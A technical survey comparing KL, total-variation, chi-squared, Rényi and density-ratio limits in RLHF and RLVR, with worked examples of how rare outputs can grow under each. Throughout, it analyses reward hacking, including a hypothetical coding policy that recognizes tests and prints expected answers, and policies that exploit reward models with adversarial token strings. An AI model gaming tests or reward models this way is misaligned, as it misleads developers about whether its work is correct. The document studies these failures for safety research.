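# Chi-squared, Rényi and density-ratio limits compared with KL regularization

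## Reference policies, density ratios and rare outputs

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action. A language model's actions are its outputs. Given a prompt, the policy π assigns a probability π(y) to every output y, and training shifts probability towards outputs that earn a high reward. The true reward (whether an answer is right, whether advice helps) is usually too expensive or too vague to compute millions of times, so developers optimize a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that only approximates it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model, a network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), it is an automatic check, such as a set of tests that a program has to pass.

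Optimizing against a proxy tends to find the proxy's errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit, which it calls an accepted error. When the researchers trained a language model against an imperfect verifier, the verifier's reward (the proxy) rose while correctness (the true reward) fell, which is overoptimization. Their analysis also suggests a feedback loop. One of the two terms that drive the growth of accepted errors is proportional to their existing share of accepted outputs, so an error that starts out rare can spread faster as it becomes more common.

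The usual countermeasure is to keep π close to a reference policy π_ref, a distribution over outputs that the developers already trust or at least know well. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) notes that in RLHF this is typically the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Such a model already writes fluently and follows instructions. Staying near it preserves those abilities and keeps the policy among outputs on which the proxy is more likely to be accurate.

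### Why the danger often sits in rare outputs

Everything that follows uses the density ratio, w(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y), which is how many times as likely an output y is under the trained policy π as under the reference policy π_ref. The mean of w under the reference is 1, provided that π gives no probability to outputs that have zero probability under the reference, because the probabilities under π sum to one.

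A rare event is a set of outputs with small total probability p under the reference. Its probability under the trained policy is q. Summing π_ref(y) × w(y) over the event gives q = p × (average density ratio on the event), so for a given p, how common the event can become depends only on how large that average can be.

Errors on rare outputs may go unnoticed, whereas errors on common outputs tend to be found because people read those outputs and reward models train on them. If p is one in a million, a test of ten thousand samples from the reference has about a 99% chance of missing the event. Suppose also that the proxy and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1 and differ only on this event. Their means under the reference then differ by at most p, which no ordinary test would detect, but under the trained policy they can differ by as much as q. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*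 (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the worry that even a reward that rarely departs from the designers' true utility can lead to very bad behaviour once an agent optimizes it. Wu and colleagues describe the same mechanism for reward models. Sparse data force the model to extrapolate, and the policy moves into the regions where the extrapolation is wrong and the score is high.

Staying close to the reference preserves any fault the reference already has, such as gaming the tests on three prompts in ten. It also does not separate good rare outputs from bad ones. A limit on the density ratio restricts an ingenious proof as much as an ingenious cheat, which is why it reduces performance. Moya and colleagues prove that no controller using only the verifier's record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers, and they count regularization among the methods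 this result covers.

### Penalties and constraints

Developers can enforce closeness in two ways. A penalty subtracts β times a divergence from the reward, so that training maximizes

E_π[r(y)] − β D(π, π_ref),

where r is the proxy reward, E_π the mean under the trained policy, D a measure of how far apart the two policies are and β the strength of the penalty. A constraint maximizes E_π[r(y)] alone and forbids D to exceed a fixed budget. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, β "prices movement away from the reference distribution".

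The optimum of a penalized problem also solves a constrained problem whose budget equals the optimum's divergence D from the reference, but the developer does not choose that budget directly. The reference has zero penalty, and the optimum's penalized objective must be at least as high as the reference's, so D is at most the gain in mean proxy reward divided by β. With rewards between 0 and 1, this gives D ≤ 1/β. At β = 0.05 the guarantee is only D ≤ 20, and if the proxy is unbounded there may be no guarantee.

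Lambert recounts in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that the first work to apply RLHF to language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, set a target divergence from the reference. A feedback controller adjusted the penalty coefficient β by at most 2% at each update until training settled near the target. Runs with different random seeds then ended at similar distances from the reference. A small fixed β later became more common.

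### f-divergences and the price of a large ratio

Most of the measures in this comparison belong to one family. Take a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is the mean of f(w) under the reference:

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_ref[f(w)].

Since the mean of w is 1 and f is convex, the result is never negative, and it is zero when the policies coincide. The measures and limits that later sections examine are these:

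- Total variation, with f(w) = ½|w − 1|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event.
- Reverse KL, written KL(π || π_ref), with f(w) = w log w, is the mean of log w under the trained policy, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.
- Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), with f(w) = −log w, is the same formula with the two policies exchanged.
- Chi-squared divergence, with f(w) = (w − 1)², is the mean squared distance of the ratio from 1 under the reference (some papers put a factor of one half in front).
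- Rényi divergence of order α is the logarithm of the reference mean of w^α, divided by α − 1, and it tends to reverse KL as α tends to 1.
- Max-divergence is the logarithm of the largest density ratio over all outputs, so that holding it to log k amounts to a density-ratio cap, w(y) ≤ k for every output.
- A support constraint requires that the policy give no probability to outputs to which the reference gives none, or gives less than some threshold.

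A small example shows how much the choice of f matters. Suppose a coding prompt has three possible outputs: A is a sound solution, B is an incomplete one, and C is a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. One trained policy moves 0.09 of probability from B to A, which raises the ratio on A to 1.18. Another moves the same amount from B to C, which raises the ratio on C to 10.

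| Measure | 0.09 moved from B to A | 0.09 moved from B to C |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Reverse KL | 0.016 | 0.149 |
| Forward KL | 0.017 | 0.076 |
| Chi-squared | 0.033 | 0.827 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 0.032 | 0.602 |
| Max-divergence | 0.166 | 2.303 |

Total variation is the same in both cases, but when the probability goes to the rare output, reverse KL is about nine times larger and chi-squared about 25 times larger. Forward KL also rises, but its term for C is negative (−0.023) because −log w falls as w grows. The positive contribution comes entirely from the probability that B has lost.

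An event whose outputs all have ratio w contributes p f(w) to the divergence. Since p = q/w, this equals q × f(w)/w, so each unit of probability the policy places on the event adds f(w)/w. As the ratio rises from 10 to 1,000, this amount barely changes for total variation, from 0.45 to 0.4995. For reverse KL it is log w, which triples from 2.3 to 6.9. For chi-squared it is roughly w, and rises from 8.1 to 998. A cap of 10 on the ratio rules out any policy with a ratio of 1,000.

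### The common question and the yardstick

Cohen and colleagues say that under a reverse KL constraint, very bad outcomes that are unlikely under the reference policy remain very unlikely. How unlikely depends on the KL budget. For each constraint, we therefore ask how large an event's probability q can become under the constrained policy if its probability under the reference is p.

For any f-divergence the problem reduces to two outcomes, the event and everything else. Among all policies that give the event probability q, the cheapest one multiplies every output inside it by the same factor, q/p, and every output outside it by (1 − q)/(1 − p). Uneven ratios with the same averages cost at least as much, since f is convex. The least divergence at which the event can reach q is then

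p f(q/p) + (1 − p) f((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This sum grows as q rises above p, and the largest permitted q is the point at which it uses up the budget.

Comparing constraints also requires budgets that correspond to one another, since 0.5 of total variation and 0.5 nats of KL have no common unit. The yardstick for the later sections is an event with p = one in a million, and each budget is the one that a density-ratio cap of k = 10 would imply:

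| Constraint | Budget implied by w ≤ 10 |
|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.9 |
| Reverse KL | ln 10 = 2.303 nats |
| Chi-squared | 9 |
| Rényi divergence, any order α above 1 | ln 10 = 2.303 |

All four numbers come from a single policy. It produces only a set of outputs that together hold one tenth of the reference's probability, each 10 times as often as the reference does. The ratio w is therefore 10 on that tenth of the reference and 0 on the rest. Total variation is ½(0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9, and chi-squared is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9. KL and Rényi both equal ln 10, because log w is ln 10 on every output the policy produces. No policy under the cap can exceed these values, because a convex function of a ratio between 0 and 10 with mean 1 has its largest average when the ratio takes only the values 0 and 10. The cap does not bound forward KL, which is infinite for this policy because it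 drops nine tenths of the reference.

Each budget is thus the smallest that still allows every policy the cap allows, so the cap is the strictest constraint in the later results by construction. The comparison measures how much more likely a rare event can become under the other constraints than under the cap. Its maximum probability ranges from one in a hundred thousand under the cap to nine in ten under total variation.

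### Where the KL penalty stands in 2025 and 2026

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models were KL-regularized to a purely predictive base policy, but this is no longer accurate.

RLHF still uses the KL penalty, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as the typical guard against exploitation of reward-model errors. In the token-level form it describes, the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the output, while each token is penalized by β times the difference between its log-probability under the policy and under the reference. In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues distinguish this penalty from another common method, which clips the ratio between the updated policy and the current one to keep training stable but, unlike the KL penalty, does not tie the model to a fixed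 reference.

Some recent methods change the reference policy during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically resetting the reference to the latest policy works better than lowering β on a schedule. In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) replace the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's own weights. Together with a new KL estimator, this raises a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% to 53.9%. Both changes weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the original model. If each stage capped the density ratio to its own reference at k, the ratio to the first reference could still reach k^n after n stages.

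Much reasoning-focused training has dropped the penalty. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large model for coding and agent work, removes the KL term from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot AI's models from Kimi K2 to K3 use neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. He also reports that in his own group's recipe for terminal agents (models that work through a command line), a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. The final recipe set β to zero.

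Some recent work still uses a KL penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) keeps a KL term to the reference in its objective, but reports that the best strength varies by domain and that mathematics can do better with a weak penalty or none. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trains models to write database queries. In a run without the penalty, entropy (a measure of how varied the outputs are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, after which accuracy stalled. A penalty of 0.005 for the first 40 steps and 0.001 for the next 40, then none, prevented this early collapse. The penalty there served mainly to preserve exploration rather than to guard against a flawed reward.

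Lambert explains the shift by saying that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This is plausible for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but less so for code judged by incomplete tests, the case Moya and colleagues study.

Regularization is now also applied relative to the policy that generates the training samples. That policy can differ from the one being updated because it is slightly out of date or because different software runs it. *GLM-5* discards a token from the update when the probabilities that the training and sampling software give it differ by more than a factor of two. *Tmax* (2026), the paper on the terminal-agent recipe, masks tokens by an approximate total variation between the training and sampling policies. These rules resemble the density-ratio and total-variation limits above, but they compare the policy with a recent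 version of itself, so they do not bound w relative to the original reference over many updates.

Training without a penalty does not necessarily move a model far. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tended to find, among the policies that solve a new task, those closest in KL to the starting model. This tendency does not limit how far the model can move. Forward KL best predicted forgetting in that work, but a rare output that becomes ten times more likely contributes a negative term to it.

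## What a reverse KL limit permits

A reverse KL limit does bound how common a rare event can become, but the bound is loose. For reverse KL and a budget of b nats, the two-outcome formula derived earlier requires that

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ b.

Expanding the logarithms turns the left side into

q log(1/p) + (1 − q) log(1/(1 − p)) − H(q),

where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q. The middle term is never negative and H(q) is at most log 2. Therefore

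q ≤ (b + log 2) / log(1/p).

For the yardstick event, p is one in a million, so log(1/p) is 13.8. A budget of 2.303 nats then gives q ≤ 0.217, and solving the first inequality numerically gives a tighter bound of 0.203. An event that the reference produces once in a million outputs can therefore make up about a fifth of the trained policy's outputs. The corresponding density-ratio cap of 10 limits it to one in a hundred thousand.

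Extra rarity helps little, because p enters only through its logarithm:

| Reference probability p | log(1/p) | Largest q at 2.303 nats | Density ratio q/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 6.9 | 0.43 | 430 |
| 10^−6 | 13.8 | 0.20 | 200,000 |
| 10^−9 | 20.7 | 0.13 | 130 million |
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 0.095 | 95 billion |

Making the event a billion times rarer under the reference lowers its largest permitted probability by less than a factor of five.

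A developer could instead lower the KL limit. The limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats to hold the one-in-a-million event to one in a hundred thousand, as the cap does. In the earlier coding example, moving 0.09 of probability from an incomplete solution to a sound one used 0.016 nats, more than a thousand times as much. A limit of 0.000014 nats would therefore rule out almost all useful training. A limit of 0.016 nats, just enough for that improvement, would let the rare event's probability rise to about 0.24%.

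### Why a little extreme behaviour is cheap

Reverse KL takes the logarithm of each density ratio and weights it by how often the policy produces the output, so even an enormous ratio can add little to the divergence. Consider a policy that copies the reference 99% of the time and produces the rare event the other 1%. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the divergence of such a mixture by ε log(ε/p), where ε is the share of the mixture given to the rare event and p is the event's probability under the reference. With ε = 0.01 and p = 10^−6, this gives 0.092 nats (the exact figure is 0.082). If the event were a million times rarer, the exact figure would rise only to 0.22 nats.

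The mean KL is therefore weak evidence of which kind of change has taken place. A mean KL of 0.08 nats could come from a policy that has slightly altered its style everywhere, or from one that behaves normally in 99 cases out of 100 and does something the base policy almost never does in the other. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the forum post that preceded the paper, similarly points out that a policy that matches the base policy nearly all the time is hard to distinguish from it by watching its actions.

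### The optimum under a KL penalty

The bound above covers the worst policy within a budget. A penalty also has a definite optimum, which shows where training is heading if it succeeds. Define

Z = E_ref[exp(r(y)/β)] and π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the penalized objective, E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref), leaves

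β log Z − β KL(π || π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimum is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward and rescaled to sum to one.

If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then Z is at least 1, so no density ratio exceeds exp(R_max/β). *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) gives this exponential bound, up to constants, and contrasts it with a bound of order 1 + R_max/β when a chi-squared term is added to the KL penalty. The ratio comes close to exp(R_max/β) when the top reward is rare and nearly all other outcomes receive zero reward.

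For a rare event that earns Δ more than every other output, dividing the optimum's two probabilities gives

q/(1 − q) = exp(Δ/β) × p/(1 − p).

Suppose a cheat has probability p = 10^−6 under the reference policy and receives a reward of 1, while all other outputs receive 0. Under the optimal policy, its probability is 0.00015 at β = 0.2, 0.022 at β = 0.1 and 0.998 at β = 0.05. It reaches one half at β = Δ/log(1/p), where Δ is the difference in reward between the cheat and the other outputs. Here that is β = 0.072, so a developer who halves β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the cheat from about 2% of outputs to nearly all of them. If the other outputs receive 0.5 instead of 0, Δ is 0.5 and the cheat's probability at β = 0.05 is only 0.022. For a given p and β, the cheat's probability depends on Δ, which developers usually do not know in advance for a cheat they have not found.

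The earlier guarantee of at most 20 nats at β = 0.05 could not have ruled this out, because a policy that always produces the one-in-a-million event can have a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats.

### A proxy error with a Pareto tail

With a bounded reward, the damage from a rare event is at most q times the range of the reward. An unbounded proxy removes that ceiling. Let the proxy be the true reward plus an error X, and let the error have a Pareto tail under the reference:

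P(X > v) = v^(−a) for v ≥ 1, with a > 1 so that the mean is finite.

Take the outputs with an error above v as the rare event. Then p = v^(−a) and log(1/p) = a log v. Raising the event's probability to q = b/(a log v) keeps the policy within a KL budget of b, provided v is large enough for q to be below 1. Every output in the event has an error of more than v, so the event contributes at least

b v / (a log v)

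to the mean error. Since v grows faster than log v, the contribution has no upper limit. For a = 2, the mean error under the reference is 2. The same 2.303 nats as before then allow the following:

| Threshold v | p | q | Contribution to the mean error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 10^−6 | 0.167 | 167 |
| 10^6 | 10^−12 | 0.083 | 83,000 |
| 10^9 | 10^−18 | 0.056 | 56 million |

Shrinking the budget does not help either, because no positive KL budget bounds the mean of this error. Suppose a policy raises the mean error by 200. With a threshold of one million, only one output in 5,000 has to be extreme, and the divergence is 0.0036 nats. With a threshold of one billion, only one in five million has to be, and the divergence falls to 0.000005 nats.

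### When KL does control the mean error

The derivation of the optimum also yields the condition under which KL works. The penalized objective never exceeds β log Z. Putting X in place of the reward and rearranging gives, for every β > 0 and every policy within the budget,

E_π[X] ≤ β b + β log E_ref[exp(X/β)].

The right side is finite if X has an exponential moment, meaning that the mean of exp(X/β) under the reference is finite for at least one β. A normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ has one at every β, and the best choice of β gives E_π[X] ≤ σ√(2b). This bound is 2.15σ at a limit of 2.303 nats, and it shrinks to zero as the limit does. If the error has an exponential tail, P(X > v) = e^(−v), its mean can rise from 1 to at most 4.9 under the same 2.303-nat limit.

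For the Pareto error, exp(X/β) has an infinite mean at every β, so the bound gives no finite limit. The penalized problem also has no optimum, because for every policy there is another that scores higher.

Expected reward can grow without limit while KL stays bounded even if the reward's tail does not follow a power law. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a Weibull tail, P(X > x) = exp(−x^θ) with θ between 0 and 1, which is heavier than exponential but lighter than any Pareto. In their example, a selector sees n independent draws, picks the largest with probability c/log n, and otherwise picks one at random. The KL-based measure of how much its choice depends on the draws stays bounded as n grows, while the expected value of its pick grows at least as fast as (log n)^(1/θ − 1), which is log n for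 θ = ½. This growth is much slower than in the Pareto case.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and his co-authors used this observation to prove theorems about RLHF. They write the proxy as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X the error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. They first prove that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, there is another distribution with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

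The proof rescales the part of the distribution above t so that it has total probability c/t. That part then contributes at least c to the mean, and the divergence is at most about (c/t) log(1/P(X > t)). The exponential tail is the dividing line because the logarithm is then proportional to t, so the divergence stays roughly constant as t grows. If the tail is heavier, the logarithm grows more slowly than t and the divergence goes to zero.

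A further theorem extends the result to language models. They generate text one token at a time, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a token-by-token policy can produce any distribution over texts. When V is light-tailed, a KL near zero also forces the mean of V back to its level under the reference. Kwa and colleagues call the combined result catastrophic Goodhart, in which the proxy reward goes to infinity while the true utility ends up no higher than without optimization. The name comes from the maxim that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. This half of the argument holds regardless of how X and V depend on each other.

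If the error X and the true utility V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the paper states that the KL optimum reaches arbitrarily high true utility as β goes to zero. Because X and V are independent and exp(U/β) is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), the optimum reweights V exactly as it would if V were the only reward. With normal distributions, a standard deviation of 2 for V and 1 for X, and a KL budget of 2.303 nats, the optimum gains 3.84 in true utility and 0.96 in error. The argument requires finite exponential moments at every β, which normal distributions have. If the error has only an exponential tail, the objective is unbounded when β is small enough, so the limit as β goes to zero is not defined.

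The assumption that the error X is independent of the true utility V is hard to weaken. The paper gives an example in which V is standard normal and X has mean zero for every value of V, so the proxy is unbiased, but X varies only when V lies between −1 and 1. As the proxy threshold rises, the selected outputs all have large errors and come from that range. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the mean true utility, but a direct calculation gives 1, because among outputs with large errors, those with V near 1 pass the threshold most easily. With either limit, mean true utility levels off while the proxy keeps rising.

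Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization in RLHF in 2023, but the reward models in later tests looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues explain this apparent conflict by dependence between error and true utility. Outputs with a large error may also have features that people dislike, in which case true utility can fall without a heavy tail. Light tails keep the mean error finite at a given KL budget, but they do not prevent overoptimization.

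### The tails of real reward models

The risk of catastrophic Goodhart in current systems depends on the tails of their reward errors, which nobody can observe directly. Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards instead, reasoning that if the reward, which is the sum of utility and error, is light-tailed, then the error usually is too. They tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with an outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

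A sample of 16,000 texts will usually miss a one-in-a-million event, so to study the far tail, the researchers searched for token sequences with unusually high scores, using a method developed to find adversarial prompts. The best sequence they found scored only 2.24, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, far from the high reward and low divergence that the theorem describes. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it does not rule out better ones.

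In a finite set of sequences every reward is bounded, so no reward distribution is strictly heavy-tailed. In practice, a KL limit can still fail if rewards follow a heavy tail over a range wide enough to dominate the mean. Kwa and his co-authors demonstrated this by adding such an error artificially. They trained Pythia 1B with a proxy reward whose error term depended on how often the word "the" appeared, adjusting β to hold KL near 0.5 and leaving rewards unclipped. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used the word somewhat more than usual. By the end, its outputs consisted largely of "the", and the proxy reward had passed one billion. The researchers do not claim that this is inevitable, and note that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

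Zhang and colleagues ran larger tests in 2026 and also reported that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They therefore made the tail heavier by raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of outputs. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a KL penalty at β = 1 and substituted a stronger reward model, never used in training, for the true reward. With the altered scores, the proxy score generally kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed.

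The result agrees with the theory but does not isolate the effect of the tail. Raising scores to the eighth power turns a 3 into 6,561, and β stayed at 1, so the transformation also made the penalty far weaker relative to high rewards. That change of scale may have caused some of the collapse.

The second experiment left the scores unaltered. A policy learned to attack Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, by producing token sequences that need not read as language. The reward model saw the response but not the prompt. Under a KL penalty, its score kept rising while an outside reward model's score rose and then fell, so an unmodified reward model can be exploited despite the penalty. The evidence for a heavy tail is weaker. The upper tail of the scores was heavier than a normal distribution's, but so is an exponential tail, which a KL penalty can handle. The measured distributions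 also differ with the divergence used in training, so they describe the trained policies, whereas the theorems concern the tail under the reference policy.

### What follows for training with a KL penalty

The theorems prove that bad policies with a small divergence exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that catastrophic policies are one family of high-scoring policies among others. Under a fixed penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow, in which case true utility may grow too.

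They are more worried about training that holds KL at a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in 2019. Their toy model has three adjustable quantities: the quality of ordinary responses, how often the policy exploits an error, and how severe each exploit is. At a fixed KL, exploits can become more severe only if they become rarer or ordinary responses get worse. Once exploits supply most of the proxy reward, making them 10% rarer loses nearly 10% of that reward, while making ordinary responses worse loses almost none. They therefore expect the quality of ordinary responses to fall, though they do not prove that it will.

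A reader of the forum post objected that a policy can learn an exploit only if training samples it, and that a reward large enough to change the policy would stand out. The reply was that this is true of present methods, but that future training might optimize better and be harder to inspect. The post now describes detection as "difficult" rather than "impossible". The objection is strong for isolated errors, since an output with reference probability 10^−12 will almost certainly not appear in a million training samples. It is weaker when smaller errors lead to larger ones. In the experiment with "the", each additional instance of the word raised the reward, so the policy could reach extreme outputs by small steps.

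Bounding the reward of each output removes the unbounded mean error. Applying a bounded function only to the mean reward does not, because a policy can saturate that function with a few extreme outputs and otherwise match the reference policy. Clipping also has a drawback when large outcomes are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives the example of a trading agent, which would lose any incentive to consider huge gains and losses if its designers clipped its profits. If true utility is itself heavy-tailed, a KL limit implies almost nothing about the result. The paper notes that utility could then go to infinity, stay finite or go to minus infinity at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

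The KL penalty can still help. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that the policy trained on an ordinary proxy reward performed much better with KL regularization, but that the policy did better without it when the reward model had been fine-tuned to give low scores to unfamiliar outputs. Much of the benefit of KL in that comparison seems to come from compensating for a reward model that is overconfident on unfamiliar outputs, a problem that better reward modelling can also address.

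### Outputs that KL does exclude

If the reference gives an output zero probability, any policy that produces it has infinite reverse KL, so no finite budget permits that output. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this strictness can be harmful. In robot control, reference policies fitted to demonstrations often put almost all their probability near a single action in situations that the demonstrations did not cover. As the reference's variance there approached zero, the divergence and its gradients grew without limit, pulling the trained policy towards actions that were often poor. Language models rarely assign an output exactly zero probability, because the function that produces their token probabilities gives every token a positive value unless developers exclude some.

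A KL limit also tightly restricts individual strings that are extremely improbable. At a budget of 2.303 nats, the adversarial sequence found for Starling, which has a log-probability of −1,340, could make up at most about 0.17% of outputs. But most failures that developers worry about can take the form of many different strings, whose probabilities add up. A program that recognizes the tests, for instance, can be written in many ways. In the coding example, all such programs together had a reference probability of 0.01, and the same budget would let them reach 64%.

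## Total variation and support constraints

Reverse KL charges more for a rare output than for a common one, though only logarithmically more. Total variation makes no such distinction. A limit of ε holds for the change in every event's probability, so

q ≤ p + ε.

A policy reaches this bound by moving probability ε from other outputs to the event. For the yardstick event, a limit of ε = 0.9 allows q = 0.900001, compared with 0.203 under the corresponding KL limit and 0.00001 under the density-ratio cap. Making the event rarer hardly changes the result, and even an output with zero probability under the reference can receive probability ε.

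Charalambous, Tzortzis and colleagues (2013), in *Extremum Problems with Total Variation Distance and their Applications*, count this last property as an advantage because they use total variation to describe uncertainty about a probability model, and a modeller may well want to allow for outcomes that the model leaves out. The same property is a defect when total variation is used to limit a trained policy. Capping the one-in-a-million event at one in a hundred thousand would require a limit of 0.000009, which would let the policy change its behaviour on at most nine outputs in a million.

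Total variation does limit the average damage when rewards are bounded. An inequality in the same paper implies that the mean of any reward can change by at most ε times the difference between its highest and lowest values. (The paper's version of the distance runs from 0 to 2, twice the one here.) If the true reward lies between 0 and 1, a total variation of 0.01 can lower its mean by at most 0.01, however bad the outputs that the policy has made more common.

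A total-variation limit does not bound the mean proxy error when the error itself is unbounded. Under a limit of ε, a policy can give probability ε to outputs with an error above v, however large v is, and these outputs contribute at least εv to the mean. This is true even when the error has light tails. If the error is normally distributed under the reference policy, a KL limit bounds its mean, but no total-variation limit above zero does.

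### Forward KL

Forward KL, KL(π_ref || π), is similarly weak. By the two-outcome formula, a budget of b nats requires

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ b.

As p tends to zero with q fixed, the first term vanishes and the second tends to −log(1 − q). The limit therefore becomes

q ≤ 1 − exp(−b).

For small budgets, this is roughly b. A forward KL limit of 0.01 nats allows an event to reach a probability of about 1%, however rare it is under the reference. The same limit on reverse KL would hold the one-in-a-million event to about 0.16%, and rarer events to less. The cap of 10 does not bound forward KL. At a forward KL budget of 2.303 nats, the formula gives 0.9, the same as total variation on the yardstick.

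Forward KL has this weakness because it averages under the reference. Samples from the reference almost never include the event, so the policy's behaviour there barely affects the average. Forward KL reflects only the probability that other outputs have lost.

Even requiring a minimum density ratio for every output would not improve the bound. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) prove a result of this form in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, for language models and the true distribution of text. If a model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's probability by more than δ, it can overestimate another token's probability by up to 1 − exp(−δ). For policies, the condition is that w(y) is at least exp(−δ) everywhere. A policy can then multiply the probability of every ordinary output by exp(−δ) and move all the freed probability to one rare output.

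### Which outputs gain probability

The bounds so far describe the worst policy that a limit allows. Under total variation, optimization also tends to produce that policy. Cohen and colleagues prove this even for the case where the reference is the trusted policy itself. They show that if a policy has the highest proxy value within a total-variation limit, any action it makes more likely than the reference does must be optimal for the proxy, meaning that no other action leads to a higher expected proxy reward.

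Suppose a coding model has four possible outputs:

| Output | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Partial solution | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Broken program | 0.199999 | 0 | 0 |
| Test-recognizing cheat | 0.000001 | 1 | 0 |

Under a total-variation limit of 0.1, a sensible policy might move 0.1 of probability from the broken program to the sound solution, which raises the mean proxy and true rewards from 0.60 to 0.69. Moving 0.01 from the sound solution to the cheat then raises the mean proxy reward by 0.001. The total variation is still 0.1, because the sound solution is now 0.09 above its reference probability and the cheat is 0.01 above its own. The policy can repeat this exchange until the sound solution is back at 0.50 and the cheat has the whole 0.1. The mean proxy reward is then 0.70, and the mean true reward has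 fallen back to 0.60.

The proof generalizes this step. If the best policy raised a suboptimal action above its reference probability, we could move a little of that probability to an optimal action. Taking it away would reduce the distance by the amount moved, and adding it to the optimal action would increase the distance by at most that amount. The new policy would stay within the limit and score higher, so the first could not have been the best.

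The argument is sound for complete outputs, as in the example. The theorem also covers single actions within a longer sequence, where it is slightly too strong. If a policy drops the worst continuation of some opening, the conditional probabilities of all the remaining continuations rise, including mediocre ones, although none of the complete sequences containing them becomes more likely.

Cohen and colleagues claim that metrics other than KL "behave much worse", and give total variation as an example. We can test this claim on the four outputs. Each limit below is just large enough to permit the move of 0.1 from the broken program to the sound solution. The middle columns give the policy with the highest mean proxy reward within the limit, and the last column gives the highest probability that any permitted policy could place on the cheat.

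| Limit | Sound | Partial | Broken | Cheat | Largest permitted cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Forward KL, 0.047 nats | 0.638 | 0.247 | 0.114 | 0.0000015 | 0.046 |
| Reverse KL, 0.040 nats | 0.625 | 0.263 | 0.112 | 0.0000014 | 0.0053 |
| Chi-squared, 0.07 | 0.615 | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.0000013 | 0.00027 |
| Density-ratio cap, 1.2 | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.040 | 0.0000012 | 0.0000012 |

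Only the total-variation optimum makes the cheat common. Once an output's ratio is above 1, adding probability to it increases total variation at the same rate however high the ratio is, so all the added probability goes to the output with the highest proxy reward. Under the KL and chi-squared limits, the divergence increases faster as the ratio rises, and the cap prevents the ratio from rising beyond a set value. The sound solution therefore gains probability in all four cases, although it does not have the highest proxy reward.

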